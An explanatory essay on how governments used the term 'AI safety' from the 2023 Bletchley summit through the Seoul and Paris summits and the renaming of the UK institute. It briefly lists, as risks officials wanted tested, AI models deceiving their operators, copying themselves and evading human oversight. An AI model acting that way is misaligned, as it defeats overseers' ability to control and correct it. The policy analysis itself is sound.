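# What "AI safety" has meant in government policy, from the Bletchley summit to the renamed institutes

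## What did governments mean by "AI safety" in 2023?

AI safety is a field of research, and since 2023 also of government policy, that aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. From 2023 to 2025, governments, companies and campaigners disputed which harms the term covers. Some used it to mean preventing catastrophes, such as an attack with a pathogen that AI had helped design. Others wanted it to include harms people were already suffering, such as biased decisions and lost jobs. The dispute mattered in practice because governments were founding institutes and convening summits under that name. By 2024, when the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) in the United States published *Findings Recommendations AI Safety*, AI safety had become a leading concern of policymakers and regulators.

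The broad meaning of AI safety is preventing harm of any kind from AI, including discrimination, job loss and misinformation. The catastrophic meaning covers only mass harm from the most advanced AI, which could come about through misuse or loss of control. Misuse is when people deliberately use AI to do damage, for example in a cyber-attack. Loss of control is when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot readily stop. Officials seldom said which meaning they were using, so it helps to check each of their documents for five kinds of harm: weapons and cyber misuse, loss of control, bias, harm to work, and false or harmful content.

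### The argument for the broad meaning

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue for the broad meaning in *What Is AI Safety?* Under their "Safety Conception", a research project belongs to AI safety if, and only if, it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. The main rival, which they call the "Catastrophic Conception", limits the field wholly or mostly to catastrophic harms from future systems. They observe that researchers tend to state the broad definition but work with the narrow one. They point to the Wikipedia article on AI safety, which first defines the field as covering accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then adds that it is particularly concerned with existential risks.

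Even the wide definition excludes research on who may legitimately hold power over AI and research on AI's possible benefits, because neither aims to reduce harm.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini use a method called conceptual engineering, asking which concept of AI safety it would be best to have rather than what the words really mean. They say a good concept should explain why the recognised parts of the field belong together and should help to reduce harm. They fault the Catastrophic Conception on the first test because most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models. Methods for making a model resist hostile inputs, or for working out how it arrives at its answers, apply to both small and large harms. A language model produces both hate speech and instructions for a bomb because of what its training data contained, so a definition that includes research on only the bomb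 instructions would divide work on the same problem.

For the test of harm reduction, they compare imagined research communities. One ranks projects by how much harm each is expected to prevent. Another ranks them only by how much future catastrophe each is expected to prevent, so it automatically overlooks work on present harms and leaves experts on those harms out of political deliberation. The second community would also have a gatekeeping problem, because if two papers reported much the same experiment on a present-day model, only the one whose writers linked it to future systems would count as safety research. Companies might also benefit by talking about safety while resisting effective regulation.

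One objection is that catastrophe would get less attention if it had to compete with every other concern. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would lose only its automatic priority. Work on catastrophe would still come first if it prevented more harm than other work, although they suspect that it does not. This reply depends on the community's ability to estimate harm, and they concede that work on existing systems is much easier to do and to assess. A risk that nobody has yet observed could then be neglected for lack of evidence, however large it is. Somebody who thinks catastrophe fairly likely therefore has a reason to reserve some attention for it.

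### Bletchley: a broad definition and a narrow agenda

The British government faced the same difficulty when it planned the first AI Safety Summit, which Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), acknowledged that the term had no "universally agreed definition". It then used the term in its broad sense, without qualification, to mean "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI". The definition covered both intended and accidental harm, whether to one person or to the whole world, and whether physical, psychological or economic.

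The summit would cover frontier AI, the government's term for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced then available. It would also cover a few specialised systems that might have dangerous capabilities. Officials picked two risks, misuse and loss of control. Under misuse they listed help with biological or cyber-attacks, the development of dangerous technologies, and interference with critical systems. They described loss of control in a single, rather vague line about advanced systems "that we would seek to be aligned with our values and intentions".

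Officials set aside the remaining harms, which they listed as misinformation, bias and discrimination, and the potential for mass automation. The UK government said it did not mean to minimise these harms, but judged that existing international processes and each country's domestic processes could best address them. It had in mind work by the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, as well as its own white paper on AI regulation. It intended a summit on frontier risks to complement that work without duplicating it.

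The introduction names all five kinds of harm but addresses only two. The stated reason is that other forums were dealing with the rest, which doesn't imply that present harms matter less. But this arrangement works only if those forums do their share, and officials offered no evidence of what they had achieved. The summit also had room for only about 100 participants. Campaigners protested against its scope.

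The UK government also published a much wider account of the dangers in *Frontier AI*, an October 2023 discussion paper that officials wrote for the summit and marked as not a statement of policy. The paper covers all five kinds of harm under the headings of societal harms, misuse and loss of control. It explains that removing race and gender from training data tends not to prevent bias, because a model can still infer them from names and locations. It also lists IT, finance and law among the sectors where work is most exposed to disruption.

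The discussion paper also blurs the distinction made in the summit's agenda. Officials suggested that discrimination by a biased model can be seen as a kind of alignment problem, since the system is behaving in a way its developers did not intend. Their discussion of loss of control included medical algorithms that had already misdiagnosed American patients. They also recorded the opinion of some experts that "a focus on risk distracts from present harms".

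At the summit, twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. It uses both meanings of "AI safety" in consecutive paragraphs. In the first, the countries recognise a need to address a long list of concerns, including "fairness" and "bias mitigation, privacy and data protection", note the danger of deceptive content, and affirm "the necessity and urgency" of dealing with all of these issues. In the second, they discuss frontier AI, including misuse, "issues of control" and the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

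The Declaration could support both readings partly because its drafters used the word "safety" in two ways. The list of concerns includes safety alongside fairness and privacy, as if it were separate from them. The paragraph on the frontier begins with "Particular safety risks", which implies that there are other safety risks elsewhere. Without misquoting the Declaration, a minister who favoured the broad meaning could cite the urgency that the countries had attached to bias, and one who feared catastrophe could cite the frontier paragraph below it.

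The commitments gave more weight to frontier risks. For the broad range of risks, the countries resolved to cooperate through existing forums and other initiatives. For frontier risks, they resolved to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation, and they agreed to work on shared scientific evidence and risk-based national policies. They called understanding these risks "especially urgent", backed an international research network on frontier AI safety, and looked ahead to further summits. The host UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) also emphasises frontier risks, describing a consensus on AI's opportunities and risks and on the need for collaborative action on frontier AI safety.

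The Declaration names four of the five kinds of harm but does not mention people losing their jobs. It refers to employment only as one of the areas of daily life where AI is already in use and may pose risks.

### Biden's order and Harris's speech

Two days before the summit opened, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order addressed in one document the harms that British officials had divided among different forums. Its opening section lists fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, the displacement of workers, and risks to national security, and the order includes provisions on each.

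The duties on companies apply to large models. The order defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly applicable model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gives three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyber-attacks, and permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception.

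Companies developing these models had to report their training plans to the government, and how they protected the models' weights, the numbers that determine a model's outputs. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, these rules applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too. Biden imposed these requirements under the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supply for national defence.

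In the order, Biden also told his economic advisers to report on AI's effects on the labour market, and the Secretary of Labor to publish principles for employers on job displacement, job quality and collecting data about workers. The section on civil rights covers sentencing, predictive policing, public benefits, hiring by federal contractors and tenant screening. Biden also asked for a report on watermarking and detecting synthetic content, and on ways to stop generative AI from producing child sexual abuse material and intimate images of real people without their consent.

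Only Section 4 of the order has "safety and security" in its heading, which suggests that the order does not equate safety with everything it covers. That section contains the reporting duties, the biological and cyber measures and the provisions on synthetic content, while workers and civil rights have their own sections. Bias is still part of safety testing, because the order's definition of red-teaming mentions discriminatory outputs. Section 4 required developers of the largest models to give the government information, whereas the sections on workers and civil rights mostly directed agencies to write reports and guidance or to apply existing laws. President Trump had revoked the whole order by the end of January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025).

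Vice President Kamala Harris argued openly for the broad meaning in *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), a speech at the US embassy in London on 1 November, the day before she was due at the summit. She granted that AI-enabled cyber-attacks and bioweapons could endanger the existence of humanity, then turned to threats "which, to many people, also feel existential". When a faulty algorithm throws an older man off his healthcare plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and about the family of a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition. Her last example was the threat to democracy when people cannot tell fact from fiction. She concluded that, to define AI safety, governments must address "the full spectrum of AI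 risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals.

In the usual technical sense, an existential risk is one that threatens humanity's survival or its long-term future. Harris's speech moves between that sense and a broader one, which covers anything that can ruin a particular life. Someone worried about extinction could accept all her examples and still deny that they are the same kind of risk. But her definition of AI safety rests on the simpler idea that a harm counts whoever suffers it, which British officials had already accepted in their own definition. At least on paper, the British and American governments disagreed less about what AI safety meant than about which parts of it belonged at an international summit.

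Harris named three of the five kinds of harm: weapons and cyber misuse, bias, and false or harmful content. She did not mention loss of control anywhere in the speech, even in the passage on threats to humanity. She mentioned workers only in connection with ten philanthropies that had committed $200 million to causes including workers' rights.

### The founding remits of the two institutes

Each government announced an institute that week. The UK institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team inside government with an initial £100 million in funding. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave its mission as "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute would test advanced models, carry out research and share information, but it would not regulate companies or declare any system safe.

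The founding paper sets four priorities for testing:

- **Dual-use capabilities**, meaning those that could help malicious people with cyber-crime, weapons or large disinformation campaigns.
- **Societal impacts**, including biased outputs, systemic discrimination, privacy harms and effects on democracy.
- **System safety and security**, chiefly how well a model's safeguards stand up to attack.
- **Loss of control**, including whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself without help, or adapt when people try to intervene.

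This remit was wider than the agenda of the summit where Sunak launched the institute. Government scientists would now measure bias and discrimination, which officials had just assigned to other forums. The UK government's launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, promised work on risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely, which it described as unlikely but extreme. The announcement names these three kinds of harm but does not explicitly mention weapons or cyber misuse. The founding paper makes four of the five kinds of harm part of the institute's work and mentions the fifth, labour markets, only in the foreword by Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary.

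The UK government also defined "AI safety" and "AI security" in the founding paper. "AI safety" had the same broad meaning as in the introduction to the summit, in nearly the same words. "AI security" meant protecting AI systems themselves from attack, theft and leaks. Ministers meant something much wider by "security" when they renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

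The US institute was housed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The White House's *Fact Sheet Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), issued on the day of the London speech, gives the fullest statement of its remit. The institute would evaluate and mitigate "dangerous capabilities". It would also write technical guidance for regulators on watermarking AI-generated content, countering algorithmic discrimination, ensuring transparency and protecting privacy. The remit therefore covers bias and false content explicitly, covers weapons and cyber misuse only by implication, as dangerous capabilities, and does not mention loss of control or harm to work.

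The U.S. Department of Commerce's own announcement, *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), has a different emphasis. It puts evaluation of the most advanced models first and does not mention discrimination. It says the institute would study "emerging AI risks" and address "known impacts", but not what these were. Of the five kinds of harm, it includes only AI-generated content, as something to authenticate. The institute would also support the department's duties under Biden's order, which included collecting companies' test results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and the possibility that a model might replicate itself. The order therefore brought some of the agenda on catastrophic risks to the institute, although the institute's published remit hardly mentioned them.

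The institute's strategy came out in May 2024, a year before the Trump administration renamed the institute. According to NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, it rested on two principles, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. Both principles fit either meaning of "AI safety" equally well, and NIST's summary names none of the five kinds of harm. The American National Standards Institute's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024) described the institute's field as a spectrum of risks to national security, public safety and individual rights, which is close to what Harris had asked for in London. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote the strategy's line about "the understanding and mitigation of risks of advanced AI" as an example of the broad conception, but because of the word "advanced",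 a reader concerned with catastrophe could have cited the same line.

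## Did the focus on catastrophe push present harms aside?

On 30 October 2023, the day President Biden signed his executive order on AI, more than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners sent Rishi Sunak an open letter calling his AI summit "a missed opportunity". Three British groups coordinated it: the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the Open Rights Group, and Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI. Signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and the American union federation AFL-CIO. Their main objection, quoted in Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, was that the summit was a "closed door event" that was "overly focused on speculation" about existential risks from systems built by the same corporations that now wanted to shape the rules.

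The letter combined three complaints: that attention to catastrophe distracts from present harms, that it serves the large AI companies, and that the people AI affects most had no proper say. Each needs its own test, because any of them could be true without the others. For example, a government could invite trade unions to a summit and still spend the whole event on bioweapons.

The signatories wrote of people being fired by algorithm, lenders profiling applicants by identity or postcode, biometric surveillance, predictive policing, and small businesses and artists losing out to a few large companies. Their list includes two of the five kinds of harm, bias and harm to work.

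Some campaigners who did get into Bletchley made a similar argument. Twelve organisations and individuals signed a statement, the AI Now Institute's *As leaders look to international dialogues, civil society summit attendees urge prioritizing regulation*, asking governments to enforce the laws that already applied to AI and to add new ones where needed. They cited a decade of evidence on discrimination, privacy lapses and "informational harms", which loosely covers false content, and mentioned software that influences workers' pay. One signatory was the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks, so at least some people who took catastrophe seriously also held this position.

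### The distraction claim

In a 2023 editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, the editors of *Nature* made the first complaint bluntly, calling for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A House of Lords committee was milder. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition and hermeneutical injustice?* reports that its members thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and should not distract policymakers, though they would not rule out catastrophe.

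The complaint assumes that official attention is scarce. In Politico's October 2023 report *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, described a feeling that "we get one shot" before Congress stops paying attention. If he was right, Congress might pass a law on bioweapons instead of one on biased hiring.

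One reply is that governments must prepare for severe risks before they appear. Tests should be designed before an attack with an engineered pathogen, not after it. The Bletchley attendees used similar reasoning to support work on present harms, arguing that a society without the laws and institutions to deal with today's problems would be underprepared for tomorrow's. Their argument is convincing for inspection powers and legal liability, which regulators could use against either kind of harm, but less so for tests of whether a model helps somebody make a weapon, which a regulator concerned with discrimination would have no reason to develop.

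The British government replied that other bodies were already dealing with bias and employment. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes Lilian Edwards, a professor of technology law, who pointed out that the white paper ministers relied on "makes no regulatory changes". Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group added that British public bodies were already using automated decisions in ways that exposed citizens to error and bias. These comments weaken the government's reply on domestic policy, which ministers controlled, though neither shows that the OECD or the Council of Europe was idle.

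Defenders can also argue that the same testing serves both aims. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers on AI safety, found through a database search that ended on the first day of the Bletchley summit. The largest group of papers dealt with noisy data and outliers, and others with hostile inputs or poor monitoring. These are faults in existing systems, and some of the same technical problems arise in work on more advanced ones. The sample leans towards that conclusion, because the review left out most research without peer review and the online forums where much discussion of existential risk takes place. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh themselves worry that the catastrophic meaning of safety may exclude researchers who came to the subject for other reasons.

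Shared laboratory testing can show that a model's answers change with a benefits claimant's name, but not whether the benefits office lets the claimant appeal. The Bletchley attendees had this kind of limit in mind when they asked governments to examine AI where people use it.

### A direct test on the public

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments that tested the distraction claim on 10,800 people. The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each participant in a treatment group read five news headlines with their opening lines, all on one topic: existential risks, immediate harms, or AI's benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in one style, that of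 the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how large their impact would be. Only the third study used all three measures.

The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. In the first study, the matching rating for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points, whereas it should have fallen if the distraction claim were right.

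One result did suggest distraction. In the second study, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But the p-value after adjustment for multiple tests was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, and the larger third study found no such effect. Participants in the third study also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

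This is good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make people forget about bias. If anything, campaigners who want the public to worry about extinction have had the harder task. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they argue that extinction warnings have not produced sustained public engagement and that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health.

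Public concern differs from government spending, though. A person filling in rating scales can worry more about one danger without worrying less about another, but a ministry with a fixed research budget has to choose. Reading five headlines once is also unlike receiving years of advice from the same group of experts. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, saying that the result counts against distraction in individual minds but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay defending concern about existential risk, therefore goes too far in citing the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically"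 come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

Evidence about officials is thinner. *Regulating AI* (2026) counts the risks in reports by American states' AI committees. Misinformation appears in 44% of them and overreliance on AI in decision-making in 27%, while none gives attention to AI pursuing its own goals. In the states, at least, catastrophe had not dominated the agenda. The state reports are little evidence about Bletchley, where officials deliberately set present harms aside. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes the stronger charge that talk of existential risk diverts policy attention and funding. The clearest proof would be a programme on bias or employment that lost staff or money to catastrophe work, and the Bletchley attendees did not name one in their statement.

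### Company interests and the guest list

Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, made the second complaint in a speech to government leaders and AI executives on the summit's second day. In the speech, published as *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, Kak (2023) warned of "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors". She argued that if everybody assumes larger models are better, demand grows for chips, cloud computing and data that a few companies control. She also asked "safety for whom?" and doubted that the companies' voluntary promises on testing would last without laws behind them.

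The companies had supplied some of the summit's vocabulary. Infosecurity Magazine traced the term "frontier AI" to a white paper that OpenAI published in July 2023. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI then adopted it for their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and the British government used it for the summit. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, called "frontier model" an undefinable "moving-target term" that left existing models out of governance.

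Who would gain from rules on frontier models is less clear. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that only some companies could cope with licensing, so it would entrench them. Mike Levine, a spokesman for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, replied that such rules would burden companies that have vast resources and spare start-ups building less dangerous systems. Both could be right at different times, since a small developer escapes the rules until it tries to become a large one. The companies disagreed too. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to introduce licensing, while Jack Clark of Anthropic opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

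Critics worried that licences might protect large companies from competitors, and that voluntary promises might protect them from regulators. Either advantage would be a reason to examine the companies' proposals closely, but would not show that the risks were imaginary, because a company can profit from a true warning.

The complaint about the guest list is the best supported. Kak told the room that she was one of "woefully few" civil society voices there. The attendees who signed the joint statement said that only a small subset of groups had received invitations and that they could not speak for all the communities AI affects. The government had arranged workshops beforehand with two national academies (the Royal Society and the British Academy), a research institute (the Alan Turing Institute) and a technology trade association (techUK), none of which represents workers or people subject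 to automated decisions. Burke's claim that the government had "excluded" critical voices was still an exaggeration, because the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League attended. The open letter's own wording, that involvement had been "selective and limited", was more accurate.

### Funders, advisers and appointments

In Washington the argument was about who paid the government's advisers. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through a non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. It had also given the RAND Corporation, a large research organisation, more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity. Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries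 to work out how to do the most good and has made preventing AI catastrophe one of its priorities. A week later, Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that several new policy groups had links to the same movement.

Raji feared that this network would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the fellowship pursued no particular policy and did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks. Politico had found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, although it also welcomed ideological diversity. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, said that funders could not influence its findings and that analysts "can, and should" discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI.

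RAND also contributed to Biden's order. A letter to RAND published by the Senate Commerce Committee cites Politico's reporting that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for Section 4, which contains the duties on developers of the largest models. A RAND spokesperson described a smaller role, providing initial recommendations for some provisions. Even if Politico's account is right, it is evidence only that people concerned with catastrophe helped write the section that dealt with it. The order still included sections on workers and civil rights.

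The new US institute became the next point of dispute. On 14 December 2023, six members of the House Science Committee, from both parties, wrote to NIST about its plans for research grants connected with the institute. According to Politico's report, *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, they objected that NIST had not announced a competitive process. They also said that outside groups working on AI safety often hid "behind secrecy", failed to give evidence for their claims and disagreed on basic definitions. The lawmakers did not name the recipients, but Politico, citing two anonymous sources, identified RAND as one of them. NIST replied that it was exploring a competitive process, had made no decisions and maintained its scientific independence. The lawmakers' stated concern was the quality of the science, and in the passages Politico quoted they did not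 ask NIST to spend the money on bias instead.

In 2024 the dispute reached the institute's staff. VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that NIST employees had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, known for his work on training AI systems to behave as people intend. According to the story, which relied on at least two anonymous sources, they feared his links to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists defended him as "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks that Biden's order required. Kaushik also said he understood why scientists accustomed to careful measurement were uneasy about evaluating hypothetical risks.

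The appointment went ahead in April. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement, Secretary Gina Raimondo called the US institute's new leaders "the best in their fields". Christiano became head of AI safety, responsible for testing frontier models for capabilities that could threaten national security. The political scientist Rob Reich joined as an adviser to lead the institute's work with civil society.

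### Seoul: three goals and one set of promises

Kak had hoped for "a very different room" when the summit moved to South Korea. The agenda did widen. The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), agreed by ten countries and the European Union on 21 May, called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals". But the change did less to address present harms than the new wording suggests. Inclusivity chiefly meant sharing AI's benefits and narrowing digital divides between and within countries, not stopping a lender's software from discriminating. The Declaration mentions human rights and privacy but names none of the five kinds of harm.

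Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union issued a more specific statement the next day, which the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces. They promised to guard against "the full spectrum of AI risks", much as Kamala Harris had asked in London. They described two risks in detail, models that help people obtain chemical or biological weapons and models that evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. They asked for more evidence but also for "proactive measures" on such capabilities, which restates the argument for preparation. On work, they mentioned retraining and relief from burdens but not dismissal by algorithm, and they did not mention bias or false content. The statement therefore covers two of the five kinds of harm, the same two that British officials had chosen for Bletchley.

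The scientists advising the summits took a broader view. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), an interim version of a study that governments had agreed at Bletchley to support, appeared the same month. Seventy-five experts contributed, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They included four of the five critics of the summit who had signed the Bletchley attendees' statement in their own names. Raji and Chinasa Okolo were writers, and Alondra Nelson and Marietje Schaake were senior advisers.

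The interim report covers all five kinds of harm. It lists fake content, disinformation, cyber-attacks and weapons under malicious use, bias and loss of control under malfunctions, and job losses under systemic risks. The experts considered bias and harm from fake content well documented. They found no strong evidence that the systems of the time helped people make biological weapons, and reported broad agreement that those systems could not yet escape human control. They also noted that many economists expected new jobs to offset the losses, perhaps completely.

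Even so, the experts left out much of what the open letter was about. For lack of time, they covered only general-purpose AI and excluded specialised systems that perform one task. They acknowledged that these specialised systems can cause biased hiring decisions and harmful medical recommendations. Predictive policing and automated credit decisions often use such systems too. Later editions changed the coverage again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has sections on labour markets and loss of control but no separate section on bias.

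At Seoul, the companies made narrower promises than the governments. Sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which each promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Each company would set thresholds beyond which a risk became intolerable, check whether its models were approaching them, and explain how it would keep risks below them. If it could not keep a model's risks below the thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model at all.

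The Commitments do not list which risks count as severe. They mention misuse without naming weapons or cyber-attacks, and omit loss of control, bias and harm to work. Of the five kinds of harm, they cover only false content, through a promise to help users recognise AI-generated audio and images. The companies also promised to "prioritize research on societal risks", but their rule about stopping development applied only above the thresholds for severe risks.

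The companies could largely choose those thresholds themselves, with advice from governments "as appropriate". The Bletchley attendees had warned against this when they said that companies should not set their own standards and judge whether they had met them. But the companies had now put in writing a condition under which they would stop, and had promised to tell the public how they were carrying out their commitments. Their frameworks were due by the next summit, in France.

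## Why did "safety" give way to "action" in Paris and "security" in London?

The organisers in Seoul had already dropped "safety" from the summit's title. France called the next meeting, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, the AI Action Summit. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, "action" chiefly meant getting people to use AI, and President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism rather than caution. Three days after the summit ended, Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape* treats both events as part of one "demotion of safety concerns". But Kyle left out bias and kept catastrophic risk, which the governments in Paris had left out.

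### What France put on the agenda

The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* lists the five themes France gave the summit: public service AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. France also wanted AI to do less damage to the environment. The programme included some of the concerns of the campaigners who had objected to Bletchley, since work now had its own theme.

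Fifty-eight countries, including China and the co-hosts, France and India, signed the final statement, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission. The text (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) announces a platform to support public-interest AI through openly available digital tools and projects on data, auditing and computing power. The signatories planned a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs, and welcomed another, with the International Energy Agency, to study its use of energy. No earlier summit had discussed AI and energy. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, an assessment for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp concluded that the debate about AI's own sustainability had reached international politics and was "there to stay". The signatories also wanted to avoid "market concentration", which Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute had warned about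 at Bletchley.

The statement contains little, though, about the harms that campaigners had described in 2023. The observatories would help governments "anticipate" AI's effects on workplaces, but nobody promised to protect workers dismissed by an algorithm. Human rights and gender equality appear in a long list of matters for "global reflection", and the words "bias" and "discrimination" do not appear.

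The Paris statement has one short paragraph on safety. It uses the phrase "Trust and Safety", which is internet companies' term for their work on harmful content. The signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note" the voluntary commitments that came out of them. They don't ask whether the companies had published the safety frameworks that were due by then. The only risk they promise to keep addressing is AI's threat to "information integrity".

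The Paris statement covers false content and lists harm to jobs as a subject for study. It leaves out bias, misuse for weapons or cyberattacks, and loss of control. Misuse and loss of control had been the two main risks on the Bletchley agenda fifteen months earlier.

### Vance and the case against regulation

Opposition to regulation also drew attention away from catastrophic risks. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance (2025), the American vice president, said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, "the title of the conference a couple of years ago". He warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The *Spectator* opened its transcript, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*, with his line that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety".

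Vance also rejected the broad meaning of safety. He used "bias" to mean "ideological bias", a political slant in what models produce, rather than discrimination such as a lender's software rejecting applicants because of their postcode. He treated rules against misinformation as a threat to free speech because they might stop adults from "accessing an opinion" that a government disliked. On jobs, he said AI "will never replace human beings."

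Vance said that restricting AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents". Deborah Raji had made a similar argument about licensing in 2023, but she wanted lawmakers to pay more attention to bias and misinformation, while Vance wanted them to regulate less.

Vance did take the danger of foreign technology seriously. Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, quotes his warning that buying cheap systems from authoritarian states meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master" who would seize the nation's information infrastructure. This concern was about national security and had little to do with what officials at Bletchley had called safety.

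European leaders wanted lighter rules too. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* quotes Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promising to "cut red tape", although she also said AI "has to be safe". Macron also wanted less red tape but, Hallam reports, thought people would reject AI as unreliable without some regulation. In his argument, safety is mainly a way to get people to accept the technology.

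### Two governments that did not sign

The United States gave no reasons for refusing to sign the statement, according to the Law Gazette. Vance's speech suggests hostility to international regulation. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, mentions another common guess, that the Trump administration disliked the statement's language on diversity and inclusion.

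The British government briefly explained why it did not sign. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* quotes an official saying the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on "harder questions around national security". Twycross (2025), a minister in the House of Lords, repeated both reasons in a letter that July and noted that Britain had signed other agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. If both governments meant what they said, the Americans feared too much regulation, while the British wanted more attention to danger.

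The text supports the British complaint. It does not mention national security, and on governance it mostly refers to the United Nations and other existing bodies. It is harder to establish whether this was Britain's real reason for refusing to sign. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. Britain had also accepted the Seoul Declaration, which was just as vague, though ministers supplemented it the next day.

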